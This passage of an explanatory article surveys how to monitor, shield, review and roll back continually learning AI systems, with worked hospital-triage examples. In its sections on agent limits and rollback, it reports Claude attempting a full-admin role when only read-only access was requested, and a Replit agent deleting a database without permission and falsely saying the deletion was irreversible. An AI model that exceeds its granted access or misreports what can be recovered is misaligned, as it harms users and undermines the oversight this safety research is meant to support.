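| Dataset | Weighted conformal test | Earlier method that tracks failed predictions |
|---|---|---|
| Medical expenditure | 116 | 537 |
| Bike sharing | 190 | 603 |
| Superconductors | 173 | 803 |

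The advantage was much smaller under a looser standard that accepts an occasional false alarm. It disappeared on the bike-sharing data, where the delays were 156 and 154 cases. The counts also leave out any wait for outcomes, so a month's wait for hospital admissions would add a month to these delays too.

The weighted test still assumes that the weights correctly describe the new mix of cases. It also assumes that a new case may depend on which cases came before it, but not on their order. Prinster and colleagues omitted the second assumption from earlier versions of their proof. They later corrected the proof and report that the correction does not affect their experiments.

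The comparison is harder when the assistant updates after every call, because the calibration scores then come from older versions than the new score does. The p-values can shift even if the callers have not changed. The hospital could rescore the calibration calls with the current version, but only if the assistant had never learned from those calls, since its scores on calls it had learned from would look too good.

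### Why most alarms can be false

Suppose a monitor catches 99% of hazards and wrongly flags 1% of safe decisions, and hazards occur once in 10,000 decisions. In a million decisions there are 100 hazards, of which the monitor catches 99. It also flags 9,999 of the 999,900 safe decisions. The share of alarms that are right is

99 / (99 + 9,999) ≈ 1%

At the hospital, this would mean two false alarms a day and a real one about every seven weeks. The nurse would have dismissed about 100 false alarms before the first real one, and she might dismiss that one too.

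The same monitor would look much better in a test with more hazards. If one decision in 50 were dangerous, 67% of its alarms would be right. People can therefore learn little from a test full of failures about how often a monitor's alarms will be right in actual use, unless the test report separately gives the false-alarm rate on safe cases.

If one decision in 10,000 is hazardous, the monitor could flag only about one safe decision in 10,000 for half its alarms to be right. By the rule of three, the hospital would need about 30,000 safe decisions without a false alarm to be reasonably sure the rate was that low. It could instead require two monitors to agree before raising an alarm. If both had the original error rates and their errors were independent, together they would catch 98% of hazards, and about half their alarms would be right. The gain would be much smaller if a bad telephone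 line tended to cause errors in both.

Repeated checks make a false alarm more likely. If the monitor checks the assistant after each of 20 questions, with an independent 1% chance of a false alarm each time, it will interrupt 18% of safe calls. Liu and colleagues' robot monitor calls for help only when it predicts failure at 5 of the last 10 steps. This filters out isolated false alarms but leaves the person less time to respond.

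### Warnings early enough to act on

Researchers have built several monitors to predict danger. *SMARLA* (Zolfagharian, Abdellatif and colleagues, 2023) monitors a reinforcement-learning agent through its *Q-values*, the agent's estimates of the future reward from each available action. The monitor rounds these values and treats situations with the same rounded values as identical. In a simulated driving task, this reduced 115,730 situations to 136. A model trained on safe and unsafe test runs then estimates the probability that the current run will end in a safety violation.

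The most cautious alarm rule raised an alarm when the upper end of a 95% confidence interval passed 50%. The table gives the results for 1,000 simulated runs of each task.

| Task | Violations predicted | False alarms | Average steps left | Fewest steps left |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Driving a weak car up a hill | 132 of 132 | 2 | 74 | 57 |
| Balancing a pole | 99 of 99 | 11 | 105 | 67 |
| Highway driving | 40 of 59 | 46 | 3 | 1 |

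Zolfagharian and colleagues say the warnings came about halfway through a run. In the highway task, 45% of the run remained after a warning on average, but the runs were so short that this was only three steps. The monitor also missed about a third of the violations in that task, and more than half its alarms were false. At the same error rates, only about one alarm in 700 would have been correct if violations had occurred once in 10,000 runs instead of 59 times in 1,000.

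Because the monitor relies on Q-values, it can also miss errors in a way that these averages do not measure. If an agent wrongly predicts the same rewards for a dangerous situation as for a safe one, the monitor uses the same mistaken prediction and cannot distinguish the two. This is another example of a confident error on a familiar input.

Sharifi, Stocco and Briand (2024), in *System Safety Monitoring of Learned Components Using Temporal Metric Forecasting*, avoided the agent's own estimates of reward. They chose a physical measure of safety and forecast its value for the next three seconds. For a simulated aircraft that steers itself along a runway, the measure was

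distance from the centreline − 5 metres

A value of zero or more is a violation. The forecast is a range of possible values, so engineers can base the alarm on the middle of the range or on a more pessimistic value. The pessimistic setting uses a value that, according to the forecast, the true one will exceed only 0.5% of the time. The table shows the best of four forecasting models.

| Safety limit | Violations caught, middle forecast | Warnings that were right | Violations caught, pessimistic forecast | Warnings that were right |
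|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aircraft: distance from centreline | 98.5% | 99.3% | almost 100% | 92.4% |
| Aircraft: heading | 61.8% | 80.4% | 93.2% | 30.8% |
| Car: position in lane | 62.7% | 88.0% | 98.5% | 60.5% |

Pessimism caught many more violations but produced many more false warnings, especially for heading, partly because heading violations were rarer than centreline violations in the data. Even catching "almost 100%" of violations meant missing an average of 17 and giving about 4,000 false warnings. Sharifi and colleagues forecast three seconds ahead because they considered that the minimum time needed to react. When they extended the forecast to 12 seconds, the best model became less accurate. A hospital would also struggle to copy the method, because nobody can measure how close a caller is to a heart attack.

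Liu and colleagues' 2023 robot monitor predicts consequences directly, by generating 200 possible futures, each ten steps long, and averaging the risk of failure across them. The researchers compared its predictions with the moments when a person watching saw danger. The person and the monitor both marked 21% to 32% of the steps that either one marked, depending on the task. For the strongest competing method on each task, the overlap was 8% to 20%.

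Liu and colleagues do not report missed hazards or false alarms, and neither can be worked out from the overlap. An overlap of 25% could come from a monitor that catches every dangerous step but is wrong in three-quarters of the steps it flags, or from one that is never wrong but misses three-quarters of the dangerous steps. The predictions also did not match the interventions closely in time. The average gap between a predicted failure and the nearest human intervention, or between an intervention and the nearest predicted failure, was 24 to 89 steps, well beyond the ten steps that the monitor looks ahead. Only one person took part per task, and the robots moved slowly enough for mistakes to be fairly easy to repair.

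A newer robot monitor also predicts consequences, but it learns from failed attempts. *ReAP* (Liu, Qing and colleagues, 2026) first trains a detector to classify from camera images whether an attempt is going wrong. A second model uses the current image and the robot's proposed actions to predict how the detector will represent the scene afterwards, and scores that predicted scene before the robot moves. Either the current scene's score or the predicted scene's score can trigger the alarm.

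ReAP averaged 80% balanced accuracy across four simulated settings. Balanced accuracy is the average of the share of failures caught and the share of successful attempts left without an alarm, so guessing scores 50%. ReAP's first alarm came, on average, 41% of the way through a failed attempt, with a missed failure counted as 100%. Other monitors tended to be early or accurate but not both. One raised its alarm 16% of the way through in one setting, but its accuracy was 53%. Another reached 81% accuracy in a different setting, but its alarm came, on average, 81% of the way through.

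The predictions seem to depend on the robot's proposed actions. When Liu, Qing and colleagues gave the predictor actions from a different attempt at the same task, its accuracy fell from 76% to 67%. On a real robot, ReAP's accuracy was 90% for stacking plates, 80% for picking up cubes and 71% for folding cloth. ReAP led except on the cloth task, where an older monitor did slightly better on a combined measure of accuracy and earliness. The extra prediction took about 14 milliseconds.

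These tests are better than those in the earlier robot study, but the robot failed in 25% to 50% of its real attempts, so they don't measure performance when failures are rare. The researchers also recorded the alarms without acting on them, so the tests don't show whether a person or another controller could have rescued those attempts in the time left. SMARLA's tests don't show this either, for the same reason.

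### Monitors that learn

A monitor that learns from the system it watches can end up treating the dangers it misses as safe. After the first round of the work by Liu and colleagues, the person watched only when the monitor alerted them. If the monitor missed a danger, nobody was there to take over, and the data for the next round contained no sign of it.

Suppose the hospital's monitor catches 90% of dangerous calls about arm pain but only 10% of those about jaw pain, and a nurse listens only when it raises an alarm. Of 100 dangerous jaw-pain calls, she takes over 10, and the other 90 go into the files as normal. After retraining on these files, the monitor will rate jaw pain as even less dangerous. The hospital could break this cycle by having the nurse also review a random 5% of calls (ten a day), regardless of alarms. This would work for common mistakes, but if a hazard occurs once in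 10,000 calls, the random review would include about one example every three years.

Updates also make alarm counts hard to interpret. If alarms fall by half in a month when both the assistant and the monitor have changed, either the assistant has improved or the monitor has become worse at detecting errors. The hospital can tell which by running the old monitor on the same calls and regularly testing both monitors on a fixed set of calls known to be dangerous. Even if only the agent is updated, a monitor like SMARLA needs to be checked again, because retraining the agent can change the Q-values that the monitor's categories depend on.

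### AI judges with the same blind spots

Outcomes take time to become known, so a hospital might use a second language model as a judge, which reads each transcript and decides at once whether the sorting was right. This helps only with errors the judge does not share. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that judges marked wrong answers as correct when they would have given the same answers themselves. Each judge overstated the accuracy of models weaker than itself, especially those from the same company or model family. *LLM-as-a-Judge in Healthcare* (2026) warns of the same effect in clinical text, where the model that writes a note and the model that grades it may lack the same medical knowledge.

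If the assistant wrongly sorts 2% of calls, a judge that catches 90% of these errors leaves 0.2% of calls with an undetected mistake. If the judge instead makes the same mistake as the assistant in 60% of these cases and catches 90% of the rest, the undetected share is 1.28%. The hospital then sees a reported error rate of 0.72% instead of the true 2%, and has no reason to worry. If the cumulative sum is computed from the judge's verdicts, a new error that both models make will not raise it.

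Adding more judges helps less than it seems to. Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, studied a group of ten AI judges whose errors had an average pairwise correlation of 0.21. A standard formula gives the number of independent judges that would provide as much information as n correlated ones:

n / (1 + (n − 1) × 0.21)

Ten judges are equivalent to about 3.5 independent ones, which matches their finding. A hundred are equivalent to only 4.6, and adding more would never bring the figure to five. In up to 28% of Hossain and colleagues' comparisons, one system appeared significantly better than another until they accounted for the judges' shared errors.

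A different type of judge may not solve the problem either. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) compared how well language models and decision models, which are cheaper and faster, grade against written criteria. The language models repeated nearly all the confident errors of one decision model, even when they could reason at length. The study could not determine the cause. The two kinds of judge may have shared training data or read the criteria too literally, and the human graders disagreed on some cases.

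Hossain and colleagues recommend using a small set of trusted examples to measure each judge's accuracy and find the mistakes that judges share. For the triage assistant, these examples would be calls that clinicians had sorted without seeing either model's answer. According to the 2025 study of correlated errors, each pairing of model and judge also needs its own correction. Updating the assistant creates a new pairing, so the clinicians would have to label more calls when the hospital most wanted a quick verdict.

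## Limiting the harm from errors that get through

An alarm helps only if a safe response follows in time. A nurse can take over a call from the triage assistant while the caller is still on the line. On a fast-moving machine, nobody has time to step in, so engineers have to build an automatic takeover into the control system.

### Switching to a simpler controller

In the *Simplex* architecture, a learned controller runs the machine while a simpler *fallback controller* stands ready to replace it. According to *The Use of the Simplex Architecture to Enhance Safety* (2025), engineers first proposed it for testing complex new controllers on safety-critical systems and for updating them during operation. *Towards Safe Path Tracking Using the Simplex Architecture* (2025) describes what each part must guarantee. The learned controller aims for performance and need not guarantee anything. The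 fallback has to keep the machine stable and safe, even if it performs worse. A checker decides which of them is in charge, and repeats the same steps many times a second:

1. The learned controller proposes an action.
2. The checker predicts the machine's state at the next check if that action goes ahead.
3. It tests whether the fallback could still keep the machine safe from that state.
4. If so, it allows the action. If not, the fallback takes over immediately.

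Suppose a warehouse robot is moving towards a shelf at 2 m/s. Its fallback brakes at 2 m/s², but only after a delay of 0.3 seconds. The distance it needs to stop is

2 × 0.3 + 2² / (2 × 2) = 0.6 + 1.0 = 1.6 m

The switch has to come earlier than that, because the robot keeps moving between checks. If the checker runs every 0.1 seconds and the learned controller commands an acceleration of 2 m/s², the robot will have moved 0.21 m by the next check and will be travelling at 2.2 m/s, and it will need another 1.87 m to stop. The checker must therefore reject the acceleration if the shelf is less than 2.08 m away.

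These figures depend on the brakes working as expected. On a wet floor that halves the braking to 1 m/s², the robot needs 2.6 m to stop from 2 m/s. If the fallback took over 2.1 m from the shelf, the robot would hit it at 1 m/s.

The safety argument covers the checker, the fallback and the machine, and doesn't depend on how the learned controller behaves. It therefore still holds after the learned controller is updated, which suits a system that keeps learning. The drawback is that the learned controller can go only where engineers have proved that the fallback can recover. If they can prove safe stopping only from speeds up to 1.5 m/s, the robot must not go faster than that, even if it could stop safely from 2 m/s.

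In *Context-dependent Runtime Construction of Safe Regions of Attraction from Design-Time Identification*, Jäger, Friedrich and colleagues (2026) tried to loosen this restriction for mobile robots. They gave the robot several fallback controllers and calculated the states from which each could recover under the current conditions. The robot could then switch between fallbacks as well. It stayed safe when the researchers introduced faults, and when its main controller had learned by imitation.

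*Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* (2026) points out that the fallback doesn't have to do everything the learned controller does. A nurse who takes over a call has to keep the caller safe, but doesn't need to book appointments as quickly as the assistant does. The hospital's checker would have to monitor the nurses' queue as well as the call, because if every nurse is busy, the handover may come too late.

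### Shields

A *shield* corrects individual actions instead of replacing the whole controller. *Correct-by-Construction Runtime Enforcement in AI* (Könighofer, Bloem and colleagues, 2022) explains how engineers build one. They write a formal rule, for example that two robots must never collide, and a model of everything in the surroundings that affects safety. A program then treats the task as a game against the surroundings and works out which actions the system can take in each situation without ever being forced to break the rule later. The program has to look ahead because once a car enters a bend too fast, there may be no action that keeps it on the road.

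A *post-shield* replaces an unsafe action after the system chooses it, while a *pre-shield* removes unsafe actions before the system chooses. Suppose the hospital requires the assistant to ask whether the pain has spread before ending any call about chest pain. If the assistant tries to end such a call without asking, a post-shield makes it ask the question instead. A pre-shield removes the option of ending the call until the assistant has asked.

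When outcomes depend partly on chance, every action may carry some risk. In that case, a probabilistic shield blocks any action whose estimated risk exceeds a limit. The smaller risks it allows can still add up over many actions.

The guarantee is a mathematical proof about the model, so it can fail if the model is wrong about the world. A shield designed for a dry floor will allow speeds that are dangerous on a wet one. The sensors must also be accurate. If the speech software writes "tired" when the caller says "tight", the chest-pain rule won't be triggered. The rule also has to cover the danger. The assistant could follow the chest-pain rule on every call and still put a man with an aching jaw on the routine list, even though an aching jaw can be a sign of a heart attack.

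Shields also need a lot of computation. Könighofer and colleagues note that working out the safe actions for every situation in advance is impractical in a large environment. A shield can work them out during operation instead, but the method they describe has no upper limit on how long the calculation takes. So it suits only systems that can safely wait for an answer.

*Easy-to-Use Shielding for Reinforcement Learning* (2026) measured both safety and performance in a simulated grid, where an agent earned 1 point for reaching a goal and lost 1 for slipping into lava. With a shield, the agent earned high rewards early in training and committed few safety violations. Without one, it eventually earned reasonable rewards but slipped into the lava throughout training.

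In *Adaptive Probabilistic Shielding by Learning MDPs for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026), the shield had to learn its model of the surroundings. In most environments it allowed about as many violations as an ideal shield. Unshielded agents were generally less safe, even with a large penalty for violations. In three environments, updates to the shield lowered the agent's reward until it adapted to the new restrictions. The researchers also expect a lasting reduction in reward wherever risky behaviour would earn more.

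### A shield that stopped the robot

Qin and colleagues also put a shield on their simulated robots. They report that their results refuted their prediction that the shield would keep the robots safe even when newly learned skills attempted unsafe actions. When they injected unsafe actions, the shield prevented 98% to 100% of violations in five tasks with a single arm, but the robots completed none of the six tasks while the shield was on.

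One cause was that the forbidden zone was wrongly placed over the centre of the workspace, where the arm had to move. Including its safety margin, the zone extended 13 cm from the centre in each direction. Whenever the arm was inside it, the shield replaced the arm's entire action with zeros. The shield did this for 75–100% of actions, depending on the task, so it prevented violations mainly by keeping the robot still.

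The researchers also found that, in the original evaluation, the software never passed the arm's position to the shield. The shield therefore treated the arm as if it were at the centre of the zone and blocked everything. Fixing this error did not help, because the zone was still in the way.

In the sixth task, which used two arms, the shield prevented only 34.9% of violations. It tracked the position of the first arm, so it could not detect when the second went out of bounds.

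The tests give little idea of how much worse a competent robot would perform with the shield. Four of the six tasks used untrained skills, and only the two-armed robot ever succeeded without the shield, in 2% of attempts. The share of discarded actions is better evidence that the shield paralysed the robots.

The original evaluation had counted violations and blocked actions but not completed tasks, so a shield that stopped the robot got a nearly perfect result. Two simple checks would have exposed the faults: running a known good movement through the shield, and comparing the position it received with the real one. A hospital could make the same mistake with a shield that sent every caller to a nurse. The assistant would miss no emergencies, but callers with heart attacks might wait behind people with colds. Stopping is usually safe for a robot arm, but an aircraft cannot stop in mid-air.

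### Limits on what a software agent can do

Nobody can write a complete model of the internet, or even of a hospital's computer systems, so a software agent can rarely have a fully proven shield. Engineers can still restrict what the agent can do. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) describes a case inside the company in which someone asked Claude to set up read-only access to billing data, and Claude tried to use a role with full administrative control. An automatic checker blocked the attempt. If Claude's account had lacked permission to assign that role, the attempt would have failed even without the checker.

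Lonkar recommends fixed controls of this kind, such as a list of permitted tools and limits on network access and resource use. A learned classifier can help sort actions, but Lonkar advises against relying on one alone where a violation would be unacceptable. But fixed controls need upkeep. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes isolating an agent's tools as safe but demanding, because someone has to configure each new capability.

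Limits on spending or doses have to apply to the total. If the triage assistant may order up to 30 painkiller tablets at a time, ten orders could still give one patient 300. The hospital needs a limit per patient per month, with a pharmacist handling the exceptions. A limit on speed also contains the damage before anyone notices a fault:

most wrong orders = orders allowed per hour × hours until someone stops the assistant

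If a pharmacy sends out 20 orders an hour and a pharmacist checks them every two hours, up to 40 wrong orders could go out between checks. If the pharmacy holds each order until she has checked it, she can cancel all 40. But the delay could harm a man whose insulin has spoiled, so a pharmacist needs to check urgent orders immediately.

IT Brew's *How reversible is an agentic mistake?* describes a similar holding area at a cleaning company, where an agent uses job forms to update records. A second agent keeps each new record in temporary storage and notifies an employee, who can reverse the change if it would overwrite a good record.

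Some actions need a person's approval beforehand because nobody can undo them. *Revisable by Design* (2026) classifies an agent's actions by what it would take to undo them. Some actions, such as looking up a file, change nothing. Others can't be exactly undone, but a further action can make the result acceptable, as when a clinic apologises for a wrong booking and offers another. An action counts as irreversible if no such remedy exists or the cost is prohibitive. The hospital could let the assistant look up files freely, log its bookings and require a pharmacist's approval for strong painkillers.

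### Whether reviewers catch the errors

Approval is a weak safeguard if the reviewer has become used to saying yes. Anthropic reports that users of its coding agent, Claude Code, approve 97% of permission requests. To find out how carefully people read these requests, the company hired 1,053 professional testers, who knew they were in a study but not what it measured. During each session, it replaced one request with a clearly dangerous command. The testers blocked it in 143 cases, or 13.6%. The rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more requests.

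Anthropic's automatic checker blocked 937 of the same commands, or 89%. Requiring both the tester and the checker to approve each command would have raised the total only to 943. Anthropic sells the checker, and the testers had less reason to be careful than a programmer with a real database at stake, because they were not working on their own projects. The company still advises people to review high-stakes changes themselves.

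People also stop reading requests in real projects. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports of agents damaging files and found that weaknesses in user review contributed to 105. In 80 of these, the user had switched on automatic approval, often to avoid hundreds of requests per session. In 31, the request contained too little information, for example a script's name but not what the script would do to the user's files.

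Experienced reviewers are less likely to be misled by an AI system's errors, but they are still misled often. *Augmentation or erosion?* describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists read 50 mammograms with suggestions that they believed came from an AI system. The first ten suggestions were correct, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong. The least experienced readers rated 19.8% of mammograms correctly when the suggestion was wrong, compared with 79.7% when it was right. For very experienced readers, the figures were 45.5% and 82.3%. The experiment did not test rare errors, since nearly a quarter of the suggestions were wrong. Reviewers might do worse if they met only one error in a thousand.

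In *Looks Fine to Me*, Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026) tested 36 people supervising a coding agent. Some of the agent's programs contained a fault that the supplied tests did not reveal, and the participants found and repaired 28 of these 71 faults. In 79% of the cases they missed, they rated their confidence in the finished program at 4 or 5 out of 5, so asking reviewers how sure they were would not have exposed most of the missed faults.

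A visible failure seemed to make the participants more careful, but only briefly. They repaired 12 of 24 hidden faults when the agent had visibly failed in the task just before, but only 1 of 11 when one correct task came in between. Those 11 cases came from only six people. The difference remained after the researchers adjusted for task difficulty, but it needs a larger test.

### What the reviewer sees

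A reviewer can also read a request carefully and still lack the information to judge it. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a user who tells an agent to send an auditor only the totals from some invoices. The agent copies the full invoices into a file, then asks for permission to send it to the auditor. The recipient and the tool are permitted, so the request looks harmless to anyone who doesn't know what is in the file.

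The researchers asked 80 volunteers to approve or refuse 12 requests each, half of them unsafe. Each volunteer used one of four displays.

| What the reviewer saw | Unsafe requests approved | Sound requests approved | Median time |
|---|---|---|---|
| A short description | 55.0% | 91.7% | 16 s |
| The exact action | 43.3% | 90.0% | 23 s |
| The exact action, the user's instructions and a full log | 32.5% | 87.5% | 39 s |
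| The same facts, arranged to show the combined effect | 24.2% | 85.8% | 33 s |

The volunteers clearly approved fewer unsafe requests when they saw more information. The further drop when the facts were rearranged could be chance, since the adjusted estimate ranged from 20 percentage points fewer unsafe approvals to 4 points more. Even with the best display, the volunteers approved about a quarter of the unsafe requests. Half of the requests they saw were unsafe, which probably kept them more alert than a reviewer would be in ordinary work. The unsafe requests came from simulated attacks, but an agent could combine the same steps by mistake.

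A reviewer who takes 33 seconds per request would need 92 hours to review 10,000 requests. If the hospital required approval only for the 1% of actions that nobody could reverse, reviewing them would take less than an hour. *Oversight Has a Capacity* (2026) treats human attention as a limited resource in this way. Deciding which actions need review is difficult, because reviewers who labelled 125 agent actions as risky or safe agreed only moderately with each other.

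The hospital can check whether its reviewers are still paying attention by planting known errors among the requests, as *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) suggests. The software must prevent planted orders from ever reaching the pharmacy. By the rule of three, a pharmacist who catches all of 30 planted errors could still be missing up to about 10% of similar ones. Planted errors might also help keep her alert.

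### Rollback as a tested procedure

*Rollback* restores an earlier version of a system and its stored state, which limits the damage from a bad update that passed its tests. Lonkar argues that rollback has to be a tested recovery procedure, not just an instruction to restore the old settings. The saved package may need to include the earlier configuration, a snapshot of the memory, matching tool versions, and steps for converting stored data back to its old format.

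Restoring only the program can leave the fault in place. *MOSS* (Cai, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that rewrites an agent's own source code. Once the user approves a new version, the system starts it, checks that it is working, and returns to the last good version if it isn't. The agent's memory and past sessions are stored separately and survive the change. This protects the user's work, but any false notes the new version had written would remain after the system restored the old one.

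| Part of the triage assistant | What can happen if the hospital does not restore it |
|---|---|
| Model | The retrained model keeps its faulty habit |
| Memory | The old version reads false notes written by the new one |
| Tools and working procedure | A faulty script keeps producing low risk scores |
| Lessons, and the calls they shaped | The assistant derives a deleted lesson again |
| Notes on actions it has taken | It relies on an order that is no longer in the hospital's database |

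The mismatch in the last row can arise when an engineer restores a database but not the agent's notes on it. *Rollback the World, Keep the Reflection* (2026) warns that statements in such notes may be out of date after a restoration. *AgentRewind* (2026) addresses this by restoring the agent's context and surroundings together, while keeping a separate memory of what went wrong. *ChronoMem* (2026) returns an agent's whole memory to an earlier version.

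Such tools are uncommon. *Always-On Agents* (2026), a survey of agents with lasting memory, found that rollback was the rarest capability it examined. In most of the systems, nobody could trace which decisions a faulty record had affected, because the agent had not logged which records it used when it acted. Without that log, the hospital could delete the false note on chest tightness but would not know which callers to phone.

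The hospital should rehearse the whole procedure before needing it. During the rehearsal, nurses take the calls while engineers restore every part of the assistant to the same point in time and set aside the later transcripts so that the assistant cannot learn from them. If this takes six hours at 200 calls a day, the nurses must be able to handle about 50 extra calls. The engineers must then test the restored version on current calls, because conditions may have changed since developers trained it, as Qin and colleagues point out.

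In July 2025, an AI coding agent made by the company Replit deleted a database without permission from a project of Jason Lemkin, the founder of SaaStr. According to IT Brew, the agent told Lemkin that the deletion could not be reversed, but checkpoints made it possible to reverse it. Replit later made the agent search the company's documentation before answering questions about recovery. Nobody has shown that the deletion came from anything the agent had learned from earlier tasks, so the case is evidence only about recovery. It suggests that people should get recovery instructions from a source other than the agent that caused the damage.

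### Effects that rollback cannot reach

Rollback worked for the database because a copy existed and Replit controlled the system that held it. An executive at Rubrik, which sells rollback software, told IT Brew that bank transfers and actions outside a company's own systems are harder to undo. A refund is a second payment, and whoever received the first may have to agree to it. If the money has gone to a fraudster, restoring the agent that sent it won't get the money back.

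Injuries can also be irreversible. The hospital can remove the false note that put the 58-year-old on the routine list, but this does not repair the heart muscle that died while he waited. Lonkar therefore recommends identifying irreversible actions before an agent can take them, and controlling them more strictly.

The harm from disclosing a secret can sometimes be limited afterward. If an agent publishes a password, the owner can change it and make the published copy useless. If the triage assistant sends a patient's diagnosis to the wrong address, the hospital can ask the recipient to delete the message, but the patient cannot change the diagnosis.

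## Whether a system should keep learning once in service

A hospital could avoid many of the faults that learning introduces by freezing the triage assistant at the version that passed its tests. It could instead update the assistant on a schedule, perhaps every three months, and test each update before release. With *continuous learning*, the assistant would change after every call or small batch of calls, without anyone deciding when.

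A frozen assistant is still the system the hospital tested, but distribution shift gradually makes last year's test results a poorer guide to this year's calls. An update can correct a decline in performance, but it can also add a new fault. Whether it is better to update the assistant or leave it frozen depends largely on how quickly conditions change and how much data each update can learn from.

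### How a frozen model declines

*Comparison of dynamic updating strategies for clinical prediction models* (Schnellinger, Yang and Kimmel, 2021) compared a frozen model with regularly updated ones, using American lung-transplant records. The models predicted whether a patient would die within a year of the operation. The United States uses such predictions to help decide who receives donor lungs, but the official score, adopted in 2005, had changed only twice by the time of the study.

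The researchers built their first model from 2,853 patients who had transplants in 2007–2009, of whom 17.8% died within a year. They tested it on 10,948 patients from 2010–2015, of whom only 13.2% died within a year. If a model's predictions had still averaged the earlier death rate, it would have predicted about 1,950 deaths in the later group, about 500 more than occurred.

The simplest update tested, *recalibrating the intercept*, raises or lowers every patient's predicted risk together. For example, multiplying everyone's odds of death by 0.7 lowers a risk of 17.8% to 13.2% and a risk of 30% to 23%. The most thorough update, *refitting*, re-estimates all 15 numbers in the model.

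The table uses two measures besides AUC, and lower values are better for both. The Brier score is the average squared difference between the predicted probability and the outcome (1 for a death, 0 for survival). The Hosmer–Lemeshow statistic measures how far the predicted numbers of deaths are from the actual numbers.

| Strategy | Brier score | AUC | Hosmer–Lemeshow |
|---|---|---|---|
| Never update | 0.118 | 0.603 | 290.5 |
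| Recalibrate every quarter | 0.113 | 0.605 | 29.3 |
| Recalibrate every two years | 0.114 | 0.605 | 69.8 |
| Refit every quarter, on the latest quarter | 0.118 | 0.570 | 357.8 |
| Refit every quarter, on the latest two years | 0.113 | 0.602 | 25.3 |
| Refit every two years, on those two years | 0.114 | 0.601 | 77.0 |

The frozen model ranked patients about as well as the best updated ones, but its probabilities were too high. Changing one number corrected most of this error. Refitting on a single quarter's data did worse than not updating, probably because a quarter included only about 60 deaths, or four for each number in the model. Schnellinger and colleagues conclude that more frequent updating worked better whatever the method, but in their own figures this was not true of refitting on new data alone.

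The benefits were also small. Predicting a 13.2% risk for every patient would have scored 0.115, better than the frozen model and almost as good as the best updates, although nobody could have known that rate in advance. The study probably overstates the benefit of frequent updating. Each quarterly update used one-year outcomes to predict deaths among the next quarter's patients, but in practice those outcomes would have arrived many months too late.

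Updating a model can make it worse when conditions haven't changed. In the simulations in *Dynamic updating of clinical survival prediction models in a changing environment*, a frozen model's probabilities became steadily less accurate as the event rate fell. But when the rate stayed constant, the updated models were less well calibrated than the frozen one, presumably because they had adjusted to chance variation.

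A hospital can check whether an update is needed before making it. Schnellinger and colleagues tried using a series of statistical tests to choose each quarter between no update, recalibration and refitting. This method led to 12 updates instead of 24, but it performed worse than simple recalibration when it used one quarter's data at a time. *Continual updating and monitoring of clinical prediction models* argues that all such models need regular monitoring, even those that don't need constant updates, such as models that compare hospitals against a common standard.

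### Learning after every case

Schnellinger and colleagues did not test a model that learned continuously. Its main advantage would be speed, which a simple example can illustrate. Suppose the triage assistant estimates the probability p that a breathless caller needs urgent help. After each such caller, it changes the estimate to

p + α(y − p)

where y is 1 if the caller needed urgent help and 0 otherwise, and α sets the step size, as in TAME's formula. An outbreak then raises the true probability from 10% to 20%.

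| Step size α | Breathless callers before the estimate reaches 15% | Typical error at a constant 10% |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | about 69 | 2.1 percentage points |
| 0.001 | about 690 | 0.7 percentage points |

The larger step adapts ten times as fast, but coincidences also move the estimate further. Scheduled updates have the same tradeoff, because an update based on a short period is more current but noisier. Continuous learning removes the wait for the next scheduled update, but not the wait for patient outcomes.

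Testing becomes much harder when a system keeps learning in service, because an assistant that learns after every call produces 200 versions a day. Quarterly updates produce only four versions a year, and the hospital can test each one before release.

The hospital could instead limit what the assistant may learn and test the whole permitted range. If learning can only move one number between 5% and 40%, engineers can test the assistant at 20 points in that range. If learning can move 15 numbers, each with 20 possible values, there are about 3 × 10¹⁹ combinations, which is too many to test. A simple recalibration is therefore much easier to approve in advance than a full refit.

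### The American plan for medical devices

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) generally requires a new application before a manufacturer changes a medical device in a way that could significantly affect its safety or effectiveness. A law passed in 2022 allows manufacturers to get some changes authorised in advance through a *predetermined change control plan*. The agency's current recommendations are in the FDA's *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2025). The plan has three parts, which the FDA's December 2024 version explains in detail:

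- **A description of modifications**, which lists the specific changes and the performance that the modified device should achieve.
- **A modification protocol**, which sets out how the manufacturer will collect data, retrain the model, test it and release the update. It includes the pass marks.
- **An impact assessment**, which covers the benefits and risks of the changes and how the manufacturer will control the risks.

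The 2024 version covers manual updates and automatic ones, including continuous learning. The test data must be new to the model and should generally come from different sites than the training data.

Suppose the triage assistant were a regulated device with an authorised plan for quarterly recalibration. Each new version must send all of 300 test emergencies to a nurse and sort at least 90% of other test calls correctly. The FDA's rules would then apply roughly as follows:

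| Proposed change | Consequence |
|---|---|
| A recalibration that passes both tests | The manufacturer releases it and documents the change |
| A recalibration that misses one test emergency | The manufacturer cannot release it under the plan |
| A planned recalibration that skips the agreed tests | Probably a new application |
| Use of the assistant for children, if the original authorisation covered only adults | Probably a new application |
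| A minor repair that does not affect safety or effectiveness | No application, but the manufacturer documents the repair |

The pass marks matter as much as the list of changes. By the rule of three, a version that catches all 300 emergencies in the test could still miss up to about 1% of similar ones. An FDA reviewer who accepts this test accepts that uncertainty for every later version.

Manufacturers have a strong reason to follow the plan, because a significant departure from it will probably require a new application, and the FDA can seize unlawfully altered devices. Brown and Szewczyk (2025), two lawyers, explain that a plan covers only the changes it specifies under the August 2025 guidance.

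The law also makes it harder for small losses to build up unnoticed from one product to the next. Many devices reach the American market because their makers show that they are substantially equivalent to an existing device. If the existing device has changed under a plan, the maker must compare the new device with the version from before the changes. That earlier version works like the fixed reference in Lonkar's gate, although the FDA can later clear the changed device as a new reference.

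Such a plan suits an update that changes a few known numbers, but it is a poor fit for an agent that writes its own lessons, because the manufacturer cannot list those lessons beforehand. The FDA wants specific changes and pass marks, so a general promise to learn only useful lessons would probably not be enough. A commentary in the National Law Review makes the plan sound more permissive than it is, describing the FDA as reviewing the objectives that guide a device's self-modification, since reviewing every change would be impossible.

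### Continued learning under the EU AI Act

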